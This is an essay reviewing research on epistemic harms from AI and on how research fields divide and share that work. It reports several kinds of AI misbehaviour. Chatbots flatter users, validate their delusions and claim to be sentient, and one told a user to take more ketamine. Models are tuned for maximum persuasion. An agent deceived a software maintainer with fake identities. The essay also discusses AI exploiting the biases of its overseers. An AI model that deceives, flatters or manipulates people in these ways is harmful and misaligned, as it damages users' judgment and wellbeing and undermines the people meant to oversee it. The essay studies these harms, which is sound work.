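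But the cuts went well beyond the complaint. They also affected research that doesn't involve removing anyone's posts, such as psychological studies of why people believe false headlines. The government could have forbidden officials to pressure platforms and kept funding the research.

In July 2025, the administration's AI Action Plan recommended deleting references to misinformation from the government's guide to managing AI risks. The one concern about AI and belief that the administration kept was ideological slant. An executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to buy language models that give truthful answers without such slant, so the officials who buy software have to consider it. People disagree about what counts as slant, but a leaning that one model repeats to millions of users is a system-level epistemic harm.

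### When other people's cover disappears

OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework one day before Rubio closed the State Department's office and three days before the NSF's announcement. The timing was almost certainly a coincidence, but OpenAI was relying partly on the rest of society to find solutions in the same week that the American government withdrew from some of that work.

The companies would have to expand their own research a great deal to make up for a moderate loss of university research. Strauss and colleagues counted the equivalent of 53 papers on AI and misinformation from universities and 8 from the companies. If universities published about 13 fewer papers, a quarter of their output, the companies would need to publish 21 to keep the total the same, more than two and a half times as many as before.

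Some of the loss is also hard to replace with money. The Stanford Internet Observatory, whose researchers helped write the 2023 report on language models and influence operations, had already shrunk in 2024 after lawsuits, congressional inquiries and the departure of its leading staff. Safety researchers can run a persuasion experiment with a chatbot, but few know how to trace a foreign campaign across several social networks. A company investigating misuse of its own model sees only the part of a campaign that passes through its product.

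So a judgment that a problem is not neglected can go out of date without anyone revising it. The cuts are also a first test of whether safety researchers had been relying on misinformation research. DeepMind's new threshold came five months after the NSF's announcement, which would be consistent with such reliance, but the company presented the threshold as building on its own manipulation research and did not mention the cuts.

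The field has survived the American cuts. It is international, and private foundations and other governments still pay for much of it. The cuts fell mostly on the study of rumors and foreign propaganda. Research on how regular chatbot use affects people's judgment lost less because so little of it existed.

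## Which harms of capable systems fall between the fields?

The convergence of people's views falls most clearly between the fields, of all the epistemic harms that capable, widely used AI systems can cause. Researchers have measured it mainly in writing style, and nobody has settled when it becomes harmful. Persuasion and delusional belief are better covered, because psychologists, psychiatrists, political scientists and safety institutes now study them together. These researchers still depend on AI companies, which hold most of the conversation records and control how they train their models.

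To deal with a harm, a field must take an interest in it, and somebody must have a theory of how it arises, a way to measure it, the data to do so and the power to change the system. A psychiatrist, for example, may understand delusions very well but have no way of knowing how often a chatbot encourages them.

### Persuasion by conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 19 language models tried to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

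GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than when people read a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained.

Giving a model personal data so that it could tailor its arguments added only about 0.4 points to its persuasive effect, though many people had feared this kind of persuasion. Using ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence added 2.3 points, compared with telling it only to be as persuasive as it could.

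Hackenburg and his coauthors also trained a version of GPT-4o to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the program sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open-source model from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a propagandist would not need a leading company's model.

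The largest difference came from training that the researchers did not control. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. Its share of accurate claims was also about 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI had changed something in the later stages of training, but outsiders could measure only the result.

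The researchers used a language model to check 466,769 claims, after confirming that its ratings were close to those of professional fact-checkers. They rated 81 percent of the claims accurate. But when told to supply facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate only 62 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. This is presumably because a model runs out of true facts when it is pressed for more.

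The falsehoods themselves may not have made the models more persuasive. Telling one model to invent information did not significantly increase how persuasive it was, but this is a weak test because the instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

### People against machines

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a June preprint that has since been revised, compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included canvassers and debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

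| Persuader | Shift in opinion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The coaching let debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. They did slightly better afterwards, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

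The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its average reply was 294 words and began within a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to human length and speed, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

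In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

These effects had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect or any effect on donations. One conversation with a persuasive AI therefore does little lasting damage to most people's judgment. Someone who consults the same chatbot every day is in a different position, and Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations among their unanswered questions.

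All the models in these experiments had instructions to persuade, so the experiments show little about how an ordinary assistant affects its users when nobody has told it to take a side.

Other fields also have limited access to the conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example transcripts and the measurements they took from the rest. The UK AI Security Institute does not allow them to share the others, because many contain personal data and because someone could use transcripts labeled with their effects to train a more persuasive model. The restriction is a sensible precaution against misuse, but it keeps communication researchers from studying how the persuasion worked.

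### False beliefs that grow over long conversations

Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed that he was trapped in a false universe, and he followed the chatbot's advice to take more ketamine and cut ties with his family. He survived the episode. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes his case as an example of what journalists call "AI psychosis".

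Nobody knows how common such episodes are. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 0.07 percent of its users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be about 560,000 of its roughly 800 million weekly users, but the figure does not show how many of them were already ill or whether ChatGPT made them worse.

Psychiatrists have begun to count cases. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and found 28 whose psychosis a chatbot appeared to have worsened. Seventeen of them were having their first psychotic episode. The researchers judged that the chatbot had usually amplified existing symptoms, and had set off new ones in a previously healthy person in only three cases.

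Bergson and colleagues think their rate of 0.013 percent agrees with OpenAI's figure. The comparison is doubtful because OpenAI counted signs of illness in one week's conversations, while the hospital's rate depends on what clinicians happened to write down over more than three years. Clinicians may have missed many cases, since a patient's chatbot use enters the record only if somebody mentions it.

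Anthropic has conversation data that no hospital could collect. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality. Some of Claude's replies endorsed users' stories of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED". In a separate set of conversations, users gave higher than average ratings to those with at least moderate potential for such harm. Training a model on users' approval could therefore make the problem worse.

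The Anthropic researchers could mostly measure only the potential for harm, because they looked at single conversations and did not know what users believed or did afterwards. The Vanderbilt researchers knew which patients were ill but did not have their conversations, so neither group could follow one person from the first message to the diagnosis.

### What nineteen people's chat logs show

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the closest anyone has come. It examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people, many of them members of a support group for people harmed by chatbots. The researchers used a language model to label the messages and checked a sample of its labels by hand. About 15 percent of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21 percent of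 theirs. These people are not typical users, since they took part because they had been harmed.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used nearly the same logs to study who was influencing whom. In their statistical model, a delusional message from either the user or the chatbot makes later delusional messages from both of them more likely, and the effect then fades.

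The user's influence on the chatbot was the strongest at first, but it halved in less than one chatbot message. The chatbot's influence on its own later messages took about two and a half messages to halve, so a chatbot that keeps producing delusional messages adds new influence before the old has faded. On average, this accumulated influence roughly tripled the odds that the chatbot's next message would endorse a delusion, a larger increase than any other path of influence produced.

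Flattery alone would not explain this pattern, because a chatbot that only flattered would follow the user's latest message, and these chatbots also continued in the direction of their own earlier messages. The result comes from observing 19 people, not from an experiment, which would be unethical. A factor missing from the study's model, such as several nights without sleep, could have made the users' messages more delusional whatever the chatbot wrote.

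Researchers can, however, test different chatbots on the same conversation. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed 589 excerpts from such logs to newer models and recorded each model's reply. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behavior, such as endorsing a user's delusion, in 16 percent of its replies, compared with 50 percent for GPT-4o and about 70 percent for one version of Grok 4.20.

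Companies can evidently reduce the problem, but newer models were not always better, and long conversations remained a weakness. In one comparison, when researchers put 350 earlier messages before the excerpt, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user mentioned suicide rose from 30 to 41 percent. A single-question safety test would not detect this increase.

### How flattery could mislead a careful reasoner

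Chandra and his coauthors simulated conversations with a chatbot to examine flattery by itself. The simulated user is trying to decide whether a claim is true, such as the claim that vaccines are safe. In each round she says what she thinks, and the chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence and reports one. Each piece of evidence has a 60 percent chance of pointing to the truth.

The user reasons perfectly but assumes that the chatbot picks its evidence at random, so each report multiplies her odds in favor of whatever it supports by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If she starts with even odds and hears twelve more reports for a falsehood than against it, her odds in its favor rise to about 130 to 1 (1.5¹²), and she is more than 99 percent sure of it.

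Suppose she keeps voicing the false view. An impartial chatbot supports her in 40 percent of rounds, so the evidence gradually brings her back to the truth. A flattering chatbot that never lies can support her whenever at least one of the two pieces of evidence does:

1 − 0.6² = 0.64

It does so in 64 percent of rounds, and now the evidence drives her further from the truth, even though every report is accurate.

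In the simulations, flattery that included lies was worse. When every reply was of this kind, half the users became almost certain of the falsehood within 100 rounds. Making the chatbot truthful and warning users that it might be flattering them each reduced the problem, but neither eliminated it.

The simulation shows that flattery alone can mislead someone, but not that it usually does. The simulated user's only source of information is the chatbot, while most people can also ask a friend or a doctor. Joe Riley's doctors contradicted what he had read, but for months this made little difference. The simulation cannot explain that, because its user is a perfect reasoner and would have taken the doctors' evidence into account.

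Other causes are plausible. *Characterizing the spiral* points out that people use "sycophancy" to mean several things, including agreeing with a belief, elaborating on it and mirroring someone's emotions. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) is a survey that collected 185 reports of harm. Delusions were present in 55 percent of the reports, but the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in only 32 percent. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) describe a man in his thirties whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. They did not consider the chatbot the main cause of his illness, which followed drug use.

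A theory from psychiatrists covers more of these causes. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) compare the process to a rare condition in which two people reinforce each other's delusion. They argue that a lonely person is more likely to talk to a chatbot for hours and treat it as a companion, and that someone prone to psychosis may draw firm conclusions from little evidence. The chatbot adapts to what such a person writes, and its replies strengthen the belief. In 300 simulated conversations, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other, but a language model played both parts, so this is evidence about chatbots and not about patients.

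Dohnány and colleagues also identify a gap in regulation. Millions of people use general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, but companies do not market them as medical products, so the rules for medical software do not apply.

### When many people's views become more alike

Evidence on convergence comes in three kinds: experiments with people, observations of published text, and mathematical models.

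The experiments mostly concern writing. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), several studies have found that people who write with a language model produce more similar texts, even when they use models from different companies. In one, by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, readers rated short stories as more creative when the writers had received ideas from AI, but the stories were also more similar to one another, so readers as a group got less variety.

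*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports a similar change outside the laboratory. After the launch of ChatGPT, texts on several online platforms varied less in linguistic complexity. Other things changed in the same period, so the launch may not have caused this. In a separate test, when language models polished or rephrased texts that people had written, the styles became more alike while the meaning stayed the same.

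That last result is important because people can argue opposite sides of a question in the same bland style. Some diversity of thought may disappear along with diversity of style, as the title of *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) suggests, but the writing experiments do not establish this.

Evidence that AI shifts opinions does not by itself show that opinions are converging. Jakesch and colleagues found that an opinionated writing assistant moved its users' views toward its own, but if an assistant moved everyone by five points, people would disagree as much as before. The 2025 persuasion experiments are more suggestive of convergence. The most persuasive setup shifted opinion by about 16 points on average, but by about 26 among people who had initially disagreed. If one assistant argued the same side to everybody, opinions would draw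 together because its opponents would move more than its supporters. This is partly because supporters have less room to move.

Whether this continues depends on how companies design their assistants. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) presents a mathematical model of writers who adapt to an AI assistant, which may in turn learn from their writing. In a simplified version, each use moves a writer a tenth of the way toward one shared style, so after ten uses the differences between writers shrink to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, of their original size. Writers with personalized assistants can instead settle into different styles and keep much of their variety.

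Feedback matters because developers train new models on text from the internet, which now includes text that earlier models helped to write. Researchers who study "model collapse" examine how this affects the quality and variety of the models' output, while *Linguistic Monoculture* is about the people who write with the models. Neither kind of mathematical result shows whether real opinions are converging, or how fast.

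To find that out, researchers would have to track a large population's opinions for years, along with which assistants people used. They would also need to decide when agreement is a loss, since people can also converge on the truth. Personalization may not solve the problem, because it could create the silos that Marchal and colleagues warn about.

### An agent that deceives strangers

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps, for example by running code and sending messages. It may deceive someone without being asked to, because doing so helps it finish the task. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on an agent that used fake identities on a person who maintains shared code.

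Misinformation researchers would know how to investigate the fake identities, and would normally look for the person behind them and that person's motive. In this case, the person might be a customer who had given the agent a harmless job and did not expect what it did. Exposing or banning that customer would do little to stop the next agent from doing the same.

HCI researchers usually study people who use a system. A maintainer in this position has not chosen to use one, has seen no warning, and may not know that she is writing to a program. Fairness and accountability researchers would ask who owes her an explanation: the customer, the company that built the agent, or the company that trained the model. This is probably the best question to ask first, but she cannot ask it herself until she knows that she has been deceived.

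Technical safety researchers have the most developed theory of such deception. Under Shah and colleagues' agenda, it would count as misalignment. Safety researchers can also test for it by giving an agent a task in a simulated environment and watching what it does to invented strangers. They are usually most concerned with what the deception reveals about the model. Hackenburg and colleagues, for instance, cite the worry that an AI system with the wrong goals could sway the people auditing it.

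The effect on outsiders gets less attention. A volunteer software project depends on its members knowing fairly well whom they can trust. If maintainers begin to suspect that newcomers are AI agents, they may take longer to check everyone and turn away honest people. The community would then be worse at forming well-founded beliefs about its members, even if most of the agents' code was good. There seems to be little research on this, perhaps because agents that can pass as human contributors are so new.

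### Who can do what

| Harm | Who has a theory? | Who can measure it? | Who has the data? | Who can change the system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion by conversation | Psychologists, political scientists | Universities and the UK institute, in experiments | Researchers for experiments, companies for everyday use | AI companies; campaigns choose how to use it |
| Delusional belief | Psychiatrists, cognitive scientists | Psychiatrists, HCI researchers and companies, each in part | Companies have conversations, hospitals have diagnoses | AI companies |
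| Convergence of views | Modelers and fairness researchers, in part | Several fields for style; nobody yet for views over years | Companies for conversations; published text is open to all | AI companies, probably only if several act |
| Deception by agents | Technical safety researchers | Companies and safety institutes, in simulations | Companies and their customers; victims see only their own messages | AI companies, and customers who set an agent's permissions |

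Companies appear in every row of the last two columns. Courts and regulators can put pressure on them, and anyone with enough computing power can retrain an open-source model, but no academic field can decide how ChatGPT or Claude behaves.

### Does any field own these harms?

Political scientists, a misinformation researcher and a government safety body have worked together on persuasion, so the claim that no field owns these harms is too strong in its case. The 2025 experiments involved the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford, the London School of Economics, Stanford and MIT. Their authors included Helen Margetts, a political scientist; Christopher Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist who also works at the AI Security Institute; and David Rand, a misinformation researcher who had helped run the conspiracy-belief experiment. Most of the same institutions took part in the 2026 experiments,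 which the AI Security Institute funded.

Research on delusional belief is also collaborative. The team that studied the 19 users' chat logs included a psychiatrist, a professor of psychology and a professor of human-computer interaction. Dohnány's coauthors came from psychiatry departments, the UK institute and Microsoft AI. These groups lack shared data. Moore, Anthis and their coauthors ask companies to give independent researchers anonymized records of harmful and borderline cases, and the Vanderbilt psychiatrists call for studies that include patients' chat logs.

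This cooperation depends on a few people and institutions. Summerfield co-wrote both persuasion papers and the psychiatric one, and the UK institute is involved in all three. A change in the institute's remit or budget could affect research on two of the four harms.

No comparable group studies convergence. Computer scientists, linguists and fairness researchers all work on parts of it. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models* cites both an HCI experiment on AI suggestions that push writing toward Western styles and a fairness paper on what happens when many decision-makers use the same algorithm. The fields evidently read each other's work, but they do not yet share a measure of how alike people's views have become.

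### What happened with recommender systems

Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or songs that a service shows each user, raised many of the same problems a few years earlier. They can influence what millions of people believe, and the companies that run them control both the data and the design.

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray et al., 2022) had authors from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which is known for safety research, from a law faculty and an institute for information law in Amsterdam, and from several computer science departments. Others worked at Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC. They therefore included people with a theory of the harm, people who could measure it, and employees of companies that could change the systems.

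The collaboration produced a synthesis that gave the fields a common account of the values at stake and how to build them into a system. That is a real achievement, because a lawyer and an engineer need to mean the same thing by "diversity" before they can test whether a feed has enough of it. But companies do not have to change their ranking because of a synthesis, and employees who sign a paper may not be able to commit their employers to it.

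Stronger pressure came from the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to offer users at least one version of their recommender systems that is not based on profiling. Researchers also found a way to experiment without a platform's permission. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of more than a thousand volunteers. Showing them fewer hostile political posts made them feel slightly warmer toward the opposing party.

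That method is harder to apply to chatbots. A browser extension can rearrange a feed because the posts already exist, but a chatbot writes each answer anew. An extension could flag or rewrite a finished answer, but that would not show how different training would have changed it. Researchers can train open-source models themselves, as Hackenburg and his coauthors did, but the results may not apply to the leading companies' models. The team's method of choosing the most persuasive reply made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive, but the leading companies' models only about 0.6 points more persuasive.

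## Was the division of labor efficient?

The division of labor was probably efficient for epistemic harms that one field can study and reduce alone, such as the spread of rumors, but probably inefficient for those that require two fields to work together, such as the damage a flattering chatbot does to its users' judgment. Nobody has measured what more joint work would have achieved, so these conclusions rest on theory, a few documented examples and the short record of attempts to cooperate.

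### Why a research community should spread out

The classic argument for dividing research comes from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), he imagines chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models from toy parts. They all agree that the X-ray method gives any one chemist the better chance, so they all use it. But only model building would have worked, so they never find the structure.

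Each chemist chose sensibly, but together they left a promising method untried. In one version of Kitcher's model, the chance that n people succeed with a method is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the upper limit on that chance and k sets how quickly the chance approaches p as more people join. Each additional person raises the chance of success by less than the one before.

To illustrate with arbitrary numbers, suppose ten chemists can choose between X-rays, which have at best a 60 percent chance of success, and model building, which has at best a 30 percent chance, with k = 0.5. If all ten use X-rays, they have about a 60 percent chance of success. If six use X-rays and four build models, the chance rises to about 83 percent. Kitcher assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed, so their chances add up.

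Selfish chemists can come close to this split without anyone organizing them. If they are competing for a prize, a chemist will leave a crowded method when another gives her a better chance of winning. In the example, they settle into groups of seven and three, with an 81 percent chance of success. Effective altruists who look for neglected problems respond to crowding in much the same way, though for unselfish reasons.

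For epistemic harms, the argument supports having some people run survey experiments, others redesign interfaces and others change how developers train models, since nobody knew in 2016 which of these would matter most for chatbots.

### Comparative advantage and separate methods

Specialization can increase total output even when one group is better at everything. Suppose a safety lab could complete either six training experiments or three user studies in a year, while an HCI group could complete either one training experiment or two user studies. The lab gives up two training experiments for each user study it runs, while the HCI group gives up only half of one.

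If each group splits its time equally between training experiments and user studies, together they complete 3.5 training experiments and 2.5 user studies. If the HCI group does only user studies and the lab does the remaining half-study, they still complete 2.5 user studies, but they also complete five training experiments. Economists call this comparative advantage. Paul Christiano used a similar idea to argue that computer scientists were probably not the best people to improve legal institutions.

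Separation can also protect each field's methods. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who favor more cooperation, concede that independent communities can pursue their own lines of inquiry without "a forced synthesis" diluting them. An HCI researcher may learn a great deal from long interviews with twenty people, while a safety researcher may want thousands of automated tests, and a joint project that tried to do both might do them poorly.

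They add that staying out of the other field's disputes can protect an institution's funding from political polarization. The American cuts to misinformation research lend this point some support. A team that studies the inner workings of language models is less likely to face such cuts if its grant application doesn't mention misinformation.

### Why competition may not fill the gaps

Kitcher's chemists all want to find the same structure, and they would all recognize it if someone did. But researchers in different fields often disagree about which problems matter and what would count as solving them. Kitcher leaves open how best to divide people between fields, and notes that the difficulty of retraining may get in the way.

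De Langhe and Greiff (2010), in *Standards and the distribution of cognitive labour*, extend his argument to communities with more than one standard, where a standard is a shared set of goals and accepted methods. They compare standards to computer platforms. Programmers write software for the platform with the most users, which attracts more users to it.

De Langhe and Greiff conclude that Kitcher's results do not hold up once there are several standards. Crowding puts people off within a single standard because they compete for the same prize, but it draws them to one standard over another because a solution brings more recognition and funding when more colleagues care about the problem. Switching standards also requires learning new techniques and getting to know a new community.

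This seems closer to what happened with epistemic harms. A psychologist who studied how one method of training AI models affects users' judgment might find that her colleagues saw it as a question about software, while safety researchers saw it as a question about people. She would have little reason to choose the topic, even though few others were working on it.

Kitcher identifies a related problem even within a single field. Some methods achieve almost nothing until a critical mass of people uses them, so a lone researcher gains nothing by switching unless others "jump ship together". He suggests that laboratory directors can help, since their students move with them. Viola (2015) similarly argues in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* that a good distribution of effort depends on institutions inside and outside science, as well as on competition.

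Kitcher also assumes that researchers can estimate each method's chances of success. The University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor* describes an alternative by Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon, in which researchers explore a landscape of possible approaches and learn each one's value only by trying it. On that view, researchers could easily overlook a valuable region between two fields because nobody had tried the approaches there.

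### A model of two fields

A small model can illustrate when two fields should cooperate and why they might not. Its numbers do not come from data.

Each of the two fields divides one unit of effort between its own problem and a joint problem. Work on its own problem yields the square root of the effort spent, so each additional hour achieves less than the one before. Work on the joint problem yields v times the geometric mean of the two fields' contributions (the square root of their product), which is zero if either field contributes nothing.

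If both fields give a share t of their effort to the joint problem, they achieve in total:

2√(1 − t) + vt

Moving a little more effort to the joint problem adds v per unit of t and costs 1/√(1 − t). The cost starts at 1 and rises. If v is 1 or less, the cost is never below the benefit, and both fields should specialize completely. If v is greater than 1, the best share is the one at which cost and benefit are equal:

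t = 1 − 1/v²

| Value of the joint problem (v) | Best share of effort | Total achieved | Gain over full specialization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0% | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.2 | 31% | 2.03 | 0.03 |
| 1.5 | 56% | 2.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 75% | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 89% | 3.33 | 1.33 |

Specialization wastes very little when v is slightly above 1, but it wastes a fifth of what the fields could achieve when v is 2.

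Yet neither field gains by shifting its effort alone. If one gives 75 percent of its effort to the joint problem and the other gives nothing, the joint work still produces zero, and the first field's own output falls from 1 to 0.5. Two fields that specialized when the joint problem hardly mattered could therefore remain specialized long after it became important. Something like this may have happened with chatbots. Few people talked to one for hours in 2016, so research on how such conversations affect judgment would have had little value.

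Whether cooperation lasts depends on how much of the joint result each field counts as its own. Suppose v = 2 and each field counts only half. If both give 75 percent, either one does better by cutting its contribution to 43 percent. The other then does better by cutting to 30 percent, and the cuts continue until both give almost nothing. If each field counts the whole result, 75 percent is stable. Even a 1 percent contribution from one field would then make it worthwhile for the other to give about 4 percent, and their contributions would grow from there.

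### What the model assumes

The most important assumption is that work on the joint problem has no value unless both fields contribute. If the value depended instead on the ordinary average of their contributions, one field could make progress without waiting for the other.

Joint work raises the total in the model partly because returns diminish, and the last hours each field spends on its own problem achieve little. If each field's results were proportional to the effort it kept for its own problem, then at v = 2 the total would be 2 however the fields divided their time. A young field with many easy problems left has a better reason to stay specialized.

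The model also leaves out the effort of cooperating. Researchers have to learn each other's vocabulary, agree on standards of evidence and find a journal that will publish the result. If this effort reduced the payoff from cooperating by more than 0.5 in the example with v = 2, specialization would still be the better choice.

Delusional belief closely resembles the joint problem. Vanderbilt had the diagnoses and Anthropic had the conversations, so neither could have shown how a conversation led to an illness by doubling its own effort. Loss of skill is similar, because one group has to measure people's abilities over months and another has to change the model. Convergence may need more than two contributors, since it involves several companies' models and a way to measure opinions.

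Other harms fit the model badly. Misinformation researchers can trace a rumor across social networks without any help from AI developers, and a developer can make a chatbot's answers more accurate without a psychologist. Overreliance is in between. An HCI team can redesign an interface so that users check answers more carefully, but a later version of the AI model might sound so confident that users stop checking.

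### Did safety researchers rediscover known results?

Automation bias is a good test of whether knowledge crosses between fields. Scalable oversight researchers want people to be able to supervise AI systems that outperform them, but supervision fails if the supervisor accepts whatever the system tells her.

Psychologists had studied this problem for decades, but *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on scalable oversight, says that researchers in its area had "rarely investigated" either automation bias or confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. It says that human-computer interaction researchers had studied both extensively.

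Lawmakers seem to have been quicker. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to stay aware of automation bias. Researchers outside the safety community who study human oversight also build on the older work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) starts from the trade-off between trusting a machine too much and doing everything oneself. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) cites a 2010 review of complacency and automation bias and a case study of how automation erodes skills.

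A well-known result took a long time to influence experiments for which it was plainly relevant, but the evidence does not show that anyone wasted years rediscovering it. *Confirmation bias* cites reviews of the earlier research, so it did not present the problem as new. Some safety researchers had also raised the danger of biased human judges years earlier.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that fields which divide their work may "rediscover" each other's concepts without citing them. They give no example, but their survey contains a plausible one. AI ethics papers object that many benchmarks lack a definition of what they measure. A safety paper makes a similar objection to probes, tools designed to infer a model's beliefs from its internal activity, because a probe meant to detect truthfulness may instead be detecting words such as "not".

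Duplication of this kind can be useful, because two fields that reach the same conclusion by different methods give us more reason to believe it, provided somebody notices that they agree. Combining the two fields' work would be especially useful for studying epistemic harms. One ethics paper adds that evaluations can measure what a model does but not how it affects people's perceptions and behavior. Safety researchers who took that objection seriously would have to test people as well as models.

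### Relying on work that nobody checks

Specialists have to trust that others are doing their part. This trust is usually reasonable, but it can leave a gap that each side believes the other has filled.

The AI Act's rules on human oversight contain such a gap. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act makes the provider, the company that develops the system, responsible for awareness of automation bias. The deployer, such as a hospital, must appoint competent people to oversee the system. But psychologists have found that automation bias also depends on motivation, workload and the organization around the overseer, which the deployer controls. A hospital might assume that the software company has dealt with the problem, even though the company can change only the software.

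This division is between companies, but academic fields can make the same mistake. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports finding no literature on how people could oversee very large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments that automated researchers produce. HCI researchers study people who check AI recommendations, and safety researchers study how AI could help people check other AI. Researchers in either field could easily assume that the other had studied how much a person can check at all.

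The separation between fields may not have caused this gap, since automated AI research is new and a single unified field might have been just as late. Still, people in each field could find such gaps with a short search, which would take much less effort than merging the fields.

### A call for social scientists

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell, then at OpenAI, made the best-known attempt to bring psychologists into technical safety. They argued that training AI on human judgments requires studying how good those judgments are.

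Irving and Askell's main example was debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. Training then rewards the winner, in the hope that the most convincing argument will also be the true one. They thought that debate could help a good judge reach answers she could not have found alone, but that a judge with strong biases might reward systems for exploiting those biases.

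AI systems could not yet hold such debates, so Irving and Askell proposed using people in every role. In one prototype, two people saw a picture of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was. The judge could not see the picture, but each debater could show the judge one pixel at the end. The honest debater usually won in informal play. Irving and Askell distrusted this result because the judge could ask both debaters to list details quickly, which would be hard for a human liar but might not be for an AI.

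In one debate between experts on a question about theoretical computer science, the judge misunderstood the question and sided with the dishonest debater. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In a second debate, a judge could ask questions throughout. This is a small, informal example, but it supports the claim that experiments with people need more expertise than machine-learning researchers usually have.

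In OpenAI's announcement, also called *AI safety needs social scientists*, Irving and Askell wrote that the company was starting this research and hiring full-time social scientists. But a computational cognitive scientist who fitted the description estimates, in *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI*, that only zero to two such jobs opened each year. Most of them suited only people who could program and had run large experiments, so the announcement's title misled economists and anthropologists who hoped to contribute.

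The same writer doubts that safety organizations should recruit specifically from social science, and thinks that people already drawn to the central technical problems may do better work on them. The writer also found the proposed experiments unappealing because they use human volunteers to imitate an AI system rather than to understand people. This is a serious difficulty for the proposal, because comparative advantage depends on what people want to do as well as what they can do.

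The results so far are modest. *Comprehension Audits* describes progress on scalable oversight in limited settings but no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production. Few social scientists had the chance to contribute, so the modest results can hardly be attributed to them.

Irving and Askell also had a narrower aim than protecting people's judgment. They wanted to know whether people were reliable enough to train AI. The two aims overlap, because a system that learns to exploit a judge's biases could exploit a customer's too. But an experiment on judges would not show whether using a chatbot for months makes people's judgment worse.

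### A sociotechnical agenda

A broader proposal, *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* by Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, came out of discussions in 2023, mostly at a workshop run by Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. It lists 15 research directions. "Sociotechnical" means that it treats an AI system as part of a larger system that includes its users and the institutions around them. David Krueger, one of the coauthors, also co-wrote the 2020 agenda on human extinction.

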